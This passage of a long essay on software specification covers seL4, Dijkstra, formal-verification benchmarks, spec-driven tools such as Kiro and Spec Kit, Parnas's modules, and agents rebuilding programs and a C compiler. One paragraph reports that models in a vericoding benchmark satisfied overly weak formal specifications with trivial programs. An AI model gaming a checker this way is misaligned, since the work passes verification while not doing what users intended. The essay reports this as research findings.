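Even Fuchs, who wanted specifications to run, kept them separate from implementations. He thought a specification should be easy to read and use the terms of the problem, while an implementation has to use time and memory well. He also thought specifications could only be so short, because user interfaces make up a large part of many programs and somebody has to specify them in great detail. *Agile specifications* (2009) later argued that twenty years of advances might make it possible to run programs that mix ordinary code with statements in logic.

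### What a verified kernel needed

The best-known measurement of a specification, its code and the proof connecting them comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, with unrestricted control of the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of its behaviour, assuming the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work correctly. They worked in three layers and used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

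| Part | Lines in its own language | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification (what the kernel does) | none | 4,900 |
| Executable specification (how it does it) | 5,700 of Haskell | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 of C | 15,000 |
| Proof that the executable specification follows the abstract one | none | 110,000 |
| Proof that the C code follows the executable specification | none | 55,000 |

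In the same notation, the abstract specification is a third as long as the code. The proof is far longer than either, at about 200,000 lines with its libraries. The abstract specification took about four person-months to write, and the C took about two. But the C programmers were following a Haskell prototype that had taken two person-years to design, write and test, so most of the programming work went into this stage between the abstract specification and the C. The proof took about 20 person-years, including research and tools that later projects could reuse.

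The kernel's scheduler, which decides which thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next, shows how the layers differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search the threads in order of priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification but be useless. So a formal specification can be exact and machine-checked but still not sufficient in Wayne's sense. Klein and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their proof doesn't guarantee the specification describes what users expect.

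### Ordinary language and likely defaults

In the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against instructing computers in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, one of Gonzalez's main sources. Against advocates of the idea, he argued that giving the machine more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for the person, because communicating takes work too, and a badly chosen way of communicating can create more work on both sides. In his account, mathematics stagnated while people did it in words and advanced rapidly once Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it symbols. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense. He thought ordinary language was easy largely because it made it easy to write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

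The library's specification is a small example. "On the first opening day after a due date, send each borrower one email that lists everything overdue" is easy to read, but under this rule someone with one book due on Monday and another on Wednesday could get a second email on Thursday that repeats the first book. The librarians may or may not have intended that.

Dijkstra suspected that a machine programmed in English or Dutch would be as difficult to use as to make. He was wrong, at least about small programs, which people with no training can now get by asking. He had imagined a machine that faithfully carries out its instructions, including the silly ones, but when a request leaves something out, a language model fills the gap with a likely choice, based on the many similar programs in its training data. Compilers make choices too, such as where in the processor to keep a number, but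 these affect the program's speed and not what it is supposed to do. If a programmer leaves out something essential, a compiler stops with an error message.

A prompt can therefore work without being sufficient in Wayne's sense. P(S) may contain many programs the user would hate, as long as the model is unlikely to produce one.

Suppose a new feature involves ten yes-or-no choices and the prompt settles four of them. The other six leave 2⁶ = 64 possible programs, only one of which is exactly what the user wants. If the model's default matches the user's wish with probability 0.9 for each choice, independently of the others, the chance that all six match is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the probability for each choice rises to 0.99, the chance that all six match rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%, with no change to the prompt.

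If a feature has sixty open choices and an agent independently guesses each one correctly with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them match what the user wants is about 55%. With probability 0.9, it is only about 0.2%. Long programs have many places for a guess to go wrong, which gives some support to Gonzalez's claim that agents can't reliably supply the clarity that a document lacks. But real users don't care about every choice. If a feature has six open choices and the user is indifferent to three, only the other three have to match, and the chance at 0.9 rises from 53% to 73%.

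Some details are much more worth writing down than others. Suppose five of the six defaults each match with probability 0.99, but the sixth concerns something unusual about this user, so the model is right only half the time. The chance that all six match is then about 48%. Specifying the unusual choice in the prompt raises it to 95%, while specifying any one of the others barely changes it. A good prompt can therefore be short, but writing one depends more on knowing where this user differs from most users than on being precise about everything.

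### Writing the program and its proof

Formal specifications can be used to measure how much work remains after they are written. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 of them for "vericoding", in which a model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. One task is to add two numbers represented as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the output to be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. It doesn't mention carrying digits, so the model has to work that out. A proof checker accepts the answer or returns error messages. The model usually got five attempts.

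For 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, at least one of nine models found a solution. The figure was 44% in Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where models have to write more of the proof themselves. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. The models wrote the programs easily and struggled mostly with the proofs. On a subset of the tasks, adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results, as one would expect if the formal specification already contained everything the checker verified.

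The team checked a sample of the accepted answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. Models had sometimes answered these with trivial programs, which were among the programs the specifications allowed. A sorting specification that required only an ordered output would have the same fault, because a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

Scores have since risen quickly. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) published competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a formal specification, a correct program and a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote working code from the description for 92% of them on its first attempt. Given the specification and a correct program, it produced an acceptable proof for only 14%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove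 that all 1,007 programs met their specifications. They translated the task into 1,325 Lean theorems, which Opus proved at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. Opus could check a proof, read the errors and try again, and GPT-5.5 could not, so the results aren't directly comparable. With the benchmark's original checker and up to ten attempts, Opus produced accepted proofs for 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, though it may have seen the published proofs in training.

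These proofs are about programs that somebody else had already written correctly. Vericoding lets a model write its own program. The model could get it wrong, but it could also choose a program that is easy to prove things about. Since models can already write most programs of this size, I expect they can now both write and verify the program for most such problems.

Some of VeriContest's specifications are close to being programs. One problem asks for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number. The specification, as Serbanuta and colleagues restate it, defines the right answer with a helper function that moves digits one at a time from one number to another, just as the program does. The main difference is that the helper can handle numbers of any size, while the program is limited to 32 bits. This example fits Gonzalez's view well. Bursuc and colleagues also noticed that specifications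 in earlier benchmarks sometimes repeated the algorithm.

Results on larger pieces of software are mixed. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark drawn from whole software projects. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can prove or refute statements about the designs of real systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had proved all ten VeriContest theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues gave it, but it succeeded on 44.3% of the TLAPS-Bench statements at its highest effort setting, with three attempts at each. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build entire verified projects, and counts a project only if the agent proves every specification, because a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong.

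*SWE-Proof* (2026) takes real bug reports and replaces the usual tests with a formal specification. The bottleneck there was writing the specification.

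## Can a problem be specified before the program is written?

Developers often find out what a program should do by trying to build it. When they do, whoever writes the code also does some of the specifying. This makes the work harder to divide than people who say that programming is specifying usually assume. They picture one person deciding what a program must do and then another person, or a model, writing it.

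### What building teaches

In the early 1980s, some computer scientists wanted every specification finished before anyone began to implement it. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, argued that this couldn't work, because available technology can force a change in the specification. For example, a specification may let a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item, grow without limit. A programmer who stores the stack in an array, a block of memory of fixed size, gives it a maximum depth. Implementation can also suggest improvements to the specification. If a programmer builds a text editor's search command on an existing routine that handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, the programmer may decide to offer them to users. Swartout and Balzer worked through both effects in the specification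 of a controller for a package router.

Both could happen at the library. Suppose its email provider accepts 100 messages an hour. After the Christmas closure the program has 3,000 reminders to send, which takes 30 hours, so it can't send them all on the first opening day and somebody has to change the rule. The code that finds late books could just as easily find books due tomorrow, and the librarians might prefer those reminders.

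Swartout and Balzer saw value in specifications. Their research group in California was designing a formal specification language, Gist, and tools for turning Gist specifications into programs. Another member, Feather, wrote in *Specification and Transformation* (1984) that this process could not be fully automated any time soon, partly because trying to implement a specification would lead people to change it.

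By their argument, much of the skill is in noticing that a technical choice has changed what the program does, and in judging whether users will mind. A programmer who writes the array notices the limit because she has to choose a size. Someone who gives the job to an agent and looks only at the result may never learn of the limit unless the agent reports it.

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, argued that no project runs in the ideal order. Customers don't know exactly what they want, many facts become known only during implementation, and the world changes before the work is finished. Even the small programs in textbooks, they wrote, have been polished to show what the author wishes he had done.

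Parnas and Clements advised software teams to fake an ideal design process. A team should produce the documents that such a process would have produced and correct them after every discovery, so that the final set describes the system as if the designers had known everything from the start. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a tidy proof instead of the winding route by which they found it. The team should also record the designs it rejected, and why, because a maintainer will ask the same questions years later. Parnas and Clements gave the example of a requirements document for the software of the A-7E military aircraft, which testers still used to choose their tests after the software had gone into service.

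"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It", by Parnas and Clements, suggests that working out the detailed requirements might well be the hardest part of design, because usually nobody has the information in an organised form. This supports the claim that specifying takes the most skill, but not the claim that it comes first.

### Code as design

Reeves (1992), in *What Is Software Design?*, argued that source code is the only software document that counts as a finished design. In other branches of engineering, a design is finished when a separate manufacturing team can build the product from the documents without asking the designers anything. Source code meets this standard because compilers can build the program from it, at almost no cost. On this view, writing code is design work, and so are testing and debugging, which correspond to the scale models and wind tunnel tests that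 bridge engineers use.

Reeves's main evidence was that programmers revise or completely rewrite even small pieces of code during testing, which no factory would accept from its workers but everyone expects of designers. He also described a project in which his team discovered late that part of module A depended on the timing of module B. The interface that hid A's internals left no way to call B at the right moment. The team kept adding fixes to A until the design seemed to be breaking down, and Reeves and his colleagues had to volunteer unpaid overtime before management would let them change the design.

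Reeves's account conflicts with the claim by some developers that models have taken over only the construction work. In his account, compilers took that over long ago, and a model that writes code is doing design. If he is right, models have learned much of the skill that he thought the industry undervalued. Even for Reeves, though, some skill remains outside the code, because he wanted programmers to write down what they had learned about the problem but had not put in the program. This is close to Naur's view that programmers understand more than their documents contain.

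### The case for writing it down first

The traditional argument for specifying first is that mistakes cost more to fix later. Berry's *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming* reproduces a classic chart in which repairing a fault costs 1 unit if it is found while gathering requirements, 10 during coding, 30 during integration and 200 during maintenance. Agents have probably lowered the cost of repairs during coding and integration, since they can rewrite a module in minutes. They help less during maintenance, when a fault may already have sent people the wrong emails or filled a database with bad records.

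One reason Parnas and Clements gave for writing a requirements document is that programmers often don't know the field they are writing for, and without the document they settle requirements by accident while coding. This matters more with agents, which do the same, as *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out. It adds that a specification is the one thing developers can review before any code exists. In *From chat to specs*, Yanchuleff makes Amazon's case for its own tool, arguing that assistants start coding before they have understood the request, so the developer has to keep correcting them. The corrections also disappear when the chat ends, so neither teammates nor later agents can read them.

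### How Kiro and Spec Kit work

Spec-driven development has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specifications for coding agents in about 85,000 public code repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried two of the best-known tools, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. She works at the consultancy Thoughtworks and had no product of her own to promote.

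Kiro turns a request into three text documents, one after another. The requirements document lists user stories, which are short statements of what a type of user wants, each with acceptance criteria written as "given, when, then". For the library, one criterion might be "given a book due on a Sunday, when the library opens on Monday, then the borrower gets one email". The design document describes the components, data, error handling and testing plan. The last document lists tasks, each with the numbers of the requirements it serves. The developer can start the tasks one at a time and review the agent's changes for each.

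Developers use Spec Kit by typing commands into a coding assistant. It starts from a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change, and then produces a specification, a plan and a task list from templates. Checklists in these files mark points that the developer still has to clarify. In Böckeler's trial, a single specification consisted of eight files.

People and agents can both edit the documents and the code, but Agarwal and colleagues found that in practice the agent drafts the documents, while the developer supplies the intention, reads the draft and asks for changes. Parnas and Clements had expected developers to draft the requirements and users to approve them, because users could rarely write such a document themselves. Developers who work with agents now have the reviewing role that Parnas and Clements gave to users.

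Tessl, a third tool that Böckeler tried, was experimenting with a stricter rule, under which people edit only the specification and each generated file starts with a comment telling them not to edit it. When she generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed, and she had to keep making the specification more precise to get repeatable code.

### Does it help?

The tools' makers report large gains. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats a claim that Spec Kit cuts the work of writing requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to about 15 minutes of human attention plus the agent's running time, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. Even if the figure is right, it measures only how fast the tool produces documents, not whether they are good or whether the software improves.

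Böckeler's trials went badly. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it wrote 4 user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She tried to build a medium-sized feature with Spec Kit and never finished it. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run the process and review the files. The files were repetitive and sometimes already contained code, and the agent ignored parts of them. Spec Kit's research step had also described existing classes, and the agent mistook the descriptions for instructions and created the classes again. These were one person's trials of early versions in September 2025, and she still often writes some form of specification before giving work to an agent.

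The broadest independent evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and examined 266 active public repositories. Most practitioners felt that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. One team on Reddit that compared the method with direct prompting wrote after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took about twice as long.

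These are self-reports, and people who volunteer for an interview about specifications are probably more enthusiastic about them than most developers. Earlier evidence is limited. Agarwal and colleagues list one large study, of pull requests, but it defined the practice differently. The rest of their list is a study of four projects, a course with 14 students, and two frameworks evaluated by their own creators.

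Most users of the tools also read the specifications only in part or have another agent review them, so they often lose the chance to catch mistakes before any code exists. In four projects described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), first reviews reported a problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 artefacts, which gives a sense of what these users can miss.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from giving the agent a specification than from making the developer think about goals before delegating. They propose an experiment in which developers write a specification and give it to the agent, write one and withhold it, or write none, all on the same tasks. If withholding the specification made little difference, a few minutes of careful planning would work as well as eight files. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a competing framework,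 also doubts that the benefit comes from the document. It credits enforcement, meaning mechanisms that stop an agent from skipping steps, but its makers have an interest in that conclusion because enforcement is what they offer.

The repositories contain some support for Swartout and Balzer. Parnas and Clements wanted no statement in a requirements document to depend on implementation decisions, and Spec Kit's instructions to users are similar. Yet 77.6% of the specifications in the repository sample contained implementation detail, based on a language model's reading of 1,000 documents. Users said they add it when they don't trust the agent with a task, or when the agent can't know something, such as an internal system's error codes. Agarwal and colleagues also consider a third explanation, that requirements and design develop together, so it may be impossible to separate them in a document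 written before the design. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes an agent that revised its specification 14 times against the code before implementing it.

### Too confused to write the specification

Writing the specification first works least well when the developer doesn't yet understand the problem. The blog post *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* divides the work of writing a program into domain logic and representation. Domain logic is what the system does, such as treating a loan as in default after 90 days without payment. Representation is how the program stores and names things, such as whether it keeps an interest rate as a decimal or a percentage.

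Representation choices are arbitrary, but they bind everyone once a database or a business partner depends on them. Two agents with the same specification will build incompatible programs if it leaves these choices open. A diligent author could write them all down, though it would be tedious. Domain logic is harder to specify because developers are usually confused about it without knowing it. They find that one rule contradicts another, or that some case fits none of them, only when they try to make the rules exact. For example, the 90-day rule seems clear until someone has to decide when the count restarts for a borrower who misses a payment, catches up with half of it and then misses another.

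Böckeler has a similar doubt about large features that are still unclear, which need research and conversations with the people affected before anyone writes user stories. Still, drafting a specification can reduce the confusion. Several people told Agarwal and colleagues that the agent's questions and drafts showed them what they had not yet decided. Swartout found something similar in the 1980s with a tool that paraphrased formal Gist specifications in English. According to Feather, even experienced Gist users found errors by reading paraphrases of their own specifications. So the trouble comes mostly from treating the first draft as settled, and a developer who expects to revise it can start while still confused.

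### Specification debt

Programmers call shortcuts in code technical debt when they make later changes harder. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) defines specification debt similarly, as a build-up of specifications that are incomplete, inconsistent, redundant or hard to trace to the code. Bad specifications used to do limited harm because the code still determined what the program did. When agents generate code from specifications, they can copy a fault into the code, the tests and the next version.

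Agarwal and colleagues describe how such a debt arises. Suppose a specification ends a user's session after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60, it has departed from the specification. If the agent implements 30, and a month later the team deliberately changes the code to 60 without updating the document, the document has decayed. An automatic check can find the mismatch in either case but can't determine whether the code or the document is wrong, so a person has to decide. Specifications that include implementation detail decay faster, because function names and library versions change even when the program's behaviour doesn't. Urgent fixes add to the problem, since nobody writes a specification for them.

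Agents could greatly reduce the work of keeping documents up to date as Parnas and Clements advised. But most of the archived records that Agarwal and colleagues examined describe what changed and not why. Parnas and Clements thought a maintainer would most want to know about rejected designs, but none of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed mentioned a tool that records them.

Sirqueira and Faciroli also argue that the better models become at generating software, the more they depend on good specifications written by people. They offer no new data for this, and it is true only in the sense that bad specifications cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 fail because of bad code and 10 because of a bad specification. If better models cut the coding failures to 1, bad specifications cause 10 of the 11 failures, up from 10 of 40, although the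 specifications are no worse and far fewer tasks fail.

### Building several versions to find out

A developer can now have an agent build several versions of a program and let people choose among them, instead of writing a specification first to avoid wasted coding. Reeves made part of this argument in 1992, when he wrote that bridge engineers test models because bridges are expensive, but programmers can simply build the program and test it. He estimated, though, that a module of 50 to 100 lines took a couple of days to write, so it still made sense to think hard about which module to write. Now that an agent can write one in minutes, there is less reason to choose in advance. Some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed already build a prototype first when they have only a vague idea of what they want.

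This avoids some of the difficulty of specifying. Few librarians could write an exact rule for reminders, but nearly all could pick the better of two emails. Users can then do part of the work that developers regard as their special skill.

If an agent builds several versions of a program for people to choose from, the work shifts to comparing them. A feature with ten yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. An agent might build all of them, but nobody would look at that many. If the choices don't affect each other, ten comparisons of two versions are enough. Somebody still has to work out which ten choices are worth showing, and that takes much of the same understanding as writing a specification.

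Some choices also don't show up in a demonstration. The librarians could try five versions in October and like one of them without learning that the email provider can't handle the backlog after Christmas. Storage formats are just as hard to judge by looking, and they become difficult to change once the library has real records in them. Choices like these are still worth thinking through before building.

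Once the librarians have chosen a version, the specification can be written much as Parnas and Clements advise, as if everyone had known the answer from the start. An agent can draft it from that version in a minute. But the version also contains many choices the librarians never looked at, and a draft that copied them all would turn the agent's guesses into requirements. Someone who was there when the librarians chose has to pick out the choices they actually made.

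## Given a complete specification, can agents design and build a large program?

If deciding what a program must do is the hard part of software work, agents should do well once somebody has decided it for them. People almost never write a complete specification for a large program, so researchers test this with software that already exists. They hide its source code, let an agent run the program any number of times, and ask for a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can settle almost any question about what the new program should do by trying it on the old one.

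The agent still has to decide how to divide the new program into parts. People who say programming is specifying usually count this as part of the hard work, so these experiments also test that part of their claim.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a benchmark of this kind called *MirrorCode*. It covers 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for querying data, interpreters (programs that run other programs), and software for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent gets the documentation and a set of example tests, and can run the original program with any input but can't look inside it. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code and translate it piece by piece.

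The copy has to print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, which the developers took from the original project's test suite, from real data and from cases that a language model helped to write. The agent can score its code against the visible tests at any time, but on average 34% of a program's tests are held out. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the copy passes every test, including the held-out ones.

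Many benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10 of spending, even on work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode allowed a billion tokens for each attempt at a small or medium program. One run on a large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, and even two weeks is about 80 working hours. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark therefore counts gotree as unsolved, though hardly any user would notice the failure.

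The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports June solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as one that generates identifiers. None rebuilt any of the large ones, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates would take an engineer weeks to months. But the failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

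Those scores predate stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the failures on large programs may not last. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard is now harder than the June test because it leaves out the small programs, but easier because it allows ten billion tokens and seven days for each attempt.

These results call for caution because the originals are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs that a model remembered a program. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memory didn't decide most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. The agents also had to write some of their copies in Ada, which has much less public code than Go and makes a remembered Go program harder to reuse. But remembering how the original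 programmers divided the program would help in any language, and dividing the program is the part of the work that matters most here.

Even with this doubt, the gotree result goes further than the fourth step of the reassuring argument, which is that models can write the code once somebody has decided what a program must do and how to divide it. Nobody told Opus 4.7 how to divide gotree, so an agent can apparently choose a decomposition that works for a program of 16,000 lines. It is harder to tell whether the decomposition is good, because MirrorCode's tests check only what the program prints.

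### Parnas and the keyword index

David Parnas, who later doubted that automatic programming would ever mean more than a higher-level language, also gave the classic account of how to divide a program well. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, noticed that programmers learned from textbooks to divide programs into modules, parts that one person or team can build separately, but usually not how to choose the divisions.

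His example is a program that prints a keyword index. It takes each line of text, moves the first word to the end, and repeats this until it has every rotation of the line. Then it prints all the rotations of all the lines in alphabetical order. For a library that owns *Silent Spring* and *Spring Snow*, the index would be:

```
Silent Spring
Snow Spring
Spring Silent
Spring Snow
```

Someone who remembers only the word "spring" can look it up and find both books next to each other.

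Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide this program by the order of the work. One module reads the lines, another makes the rotations, another sorts them, another prints the result, and a small one calls the others in turn. The working modules all read or write the same tables in memory. To save space, the input module packs four characters into each unit of memory, so the other modules must be written to handle that format in order to read the text.

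Parnas preferred to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one to a module that hides it from the others. In his version, only a line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Any other module that needs a character calls a function, CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. A programmer can later change how the characters are stored by rewriting the inside of that function, without changing the modules that call it. The rotation module offers similar functions, which callers use the same way whether the module stores all the rotations or works out each one on request.

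Parnas then listed five decisions that people might well reverse, and compared how much of the program each change would affect.

| Change | Modules to rewrite, divided by order of work | Modules to rewrite, divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing four characters together | All of them | Line storage |
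| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of the rotations themselves | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sorting everything once, before printing | Sorting, output | Sorting |

He also thought that teams working on separate modules could start independently much sooner, because they would have to agree only on the names and inputs of some functions, not on complicated table formats, and that a reader could understand the output module without first studying the rest. But Parnas found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order in which the rotation module lists the rotations, though nobody needed to know it. This ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order, which would have left nothing to sort.

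The two programs could run identically, and Parnas pointed out that they might even be the same program after translation into machine instructions. No test of behaviour can therefore detect the difference, which matters only to whoever has to change, document or understand the code.

This limits what a "complete" specification can contain. A running copy of gotree determines what the new program must print, but it doesn't show which of gotree's design decisions users will want to reverse next year, and by Parnas's criterion those decisions should determine the modules. An agent can guess some of them, such as file formats and storage, because these change in most projects and the model was trained on the history of a great many. But somebody has to tell it that the city plans to merge the library's catalogue with a neighbouring town's, which would be a good reason to keep everything about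 catalogue numbers in one module.

Agents also make changes faster, which weakens Parnas's argument somewhat. If storing characters differently means editing five modules, an agent can edit all five in minutes. But it has to find every place that depends on the old format, and the more places there are, the easier it is to miss one. Hiding a decision inside one module also reduces how much code an agent has to read before it can make a change safely, which matters for a model that can process only a limited amount of text at once.

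### Three files instead of fifteen

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark much like MirrorCode, provides some evidence on how agents divide programs. It tested nine models on rebuilding 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agent could run the original program and read its documentation. It could choose the programming language and every detail of the design.

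No model completely reproduced any of ProgramBench's 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, compared with a 56% solve rate on MirrorCode. Program size can't fully explain the gap, since many of the 200 are small. ProgramBench also hid all the tests, and Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of only $3.81 per program. The six-hour time limit seldom mattered, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically did so after 17 commands.

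Visible tests probably explain part of the difference. Both agents have the same complete specification, but an agent that sees a failing test knows it hasn't finished, while an agent that has only the original program must think of inputs that its copy might get wrong and try them.

Yang and colleagues studied the designs of the 207 copies that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median copy had 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 in the original, and 3 files, compared with 15. Most copies put all or nearly all the code in one file or a few files in a single folder. Agents also wrote far fewer and longer functions. At the median, Opus 4.7 wrote 39 functions where the original had 133, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 44 where the original had 182. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all its code in one go, and in about 40% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

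The agents weren't especially good at choosing a language either. Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required a different language from the original's. Opus 4.7 and its predecessor did worse under this rule, but all three GPT models did slightly better than when they chose freely, which suggests that they couldn't tell which language suited the task or themselves.

A program in three files isn't necessarily badly designed. The originals had a median age of about eight years and a median of 22 contributors, and people divide code into files partly so they can work without interfering with each other. A copy that fails up to a quarter of the tests is probably missing features, so it should be shorter. Nobody told the agents that anyone would have to change these programs, and if nobody does, one long file does no harm. The finding therefore shows what agents do by default, not how they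 would divide a program if the request included a list of likely changes, as Parnas recommended. That would be easy to test.

A better test of design is to ask experienced developers whether they would accept an agent's work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes close to this. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for accepting a change to their code, including criteria for its design. In October, the strongest models in the comparison, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 45.5% and 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on an earlier, easier version. Solutions that fail an essential criterion get zero and the rest get a weighted score, so these figures aren't percentages of tasks completed. Cognition's explanation is that models have trouble inferring what the user intends, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing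 the long-term consequences of a change. Foreseeing those consequences is very close to what Parnas thought decomposition was for.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A much larger program than gotree shows more clearly which parts of the work a person still did. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C language in early 2026. He wanted to find the limit of what the model could do. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It could also compile the video game Doom.

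C is about as thoroughly specified as any software product can be, with a published standard, large test suites, and an established open-source compiler, GCC, to compare against. Carlini asked briefly for a compiler built from scratch that was compatible with GCC, could compile Linux, and supported several kinds of processor. He left the details to the agents but specified some aspects of the design. For example, the compiler had to first translate a program into an intermediate form in which each variable gets a value only once, which makes later optimisation easier.

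He gave the agents a simple way to work together. Each ran in a loop, so when it finished one task, a new session started on another. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. No agent was in charge. Each usually took what seemed the next most obvious problem, merged its changes with the others', and kept notes for later sessions.

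Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the other feedback the agents received. He thought the checks had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". He found good test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and designed tests to catch them. He also adapted the tests to the model. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the agent's limited working memory. They could also run on a 1% or 10% sample, because Claude can't tell how much time is passing and would spend hours running tests.

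The tests also let the agents divide the work. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once nearly all of them passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel, a single enormous program. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

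Carlini solved this problem by writing a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, which he knew to be correct. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down the search. With different random selections, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

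Parnas described a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of code. In Carlini's project the assignments were mostly failing tests, and the agents produced the compiler's structure along the way. When there was no list of separate failures, a person had to create one by comparing against GCC. This took only a little code, but without it the other fifteen agents were wasted. It is a good example of decomposition as a practical skill, though it is a single episode with a model that has since been surpassed, and a later model might think of the comparison by itself.

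Carlini also gave some agents specialised jobs. One merged duplicated code, because models often write functions that the program already has. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the speed of the programs it produced, and documentation. Another criticised the design as an experienced Rust developer might and made structural changes.

The compiler relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini judged the compiler's Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's. He tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that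 had worked. One would expect this in a program whose parts depend too heavily on each other's details, but it could also happen because compilers are hard to build, and Carlini's account isn't enough to tell which.

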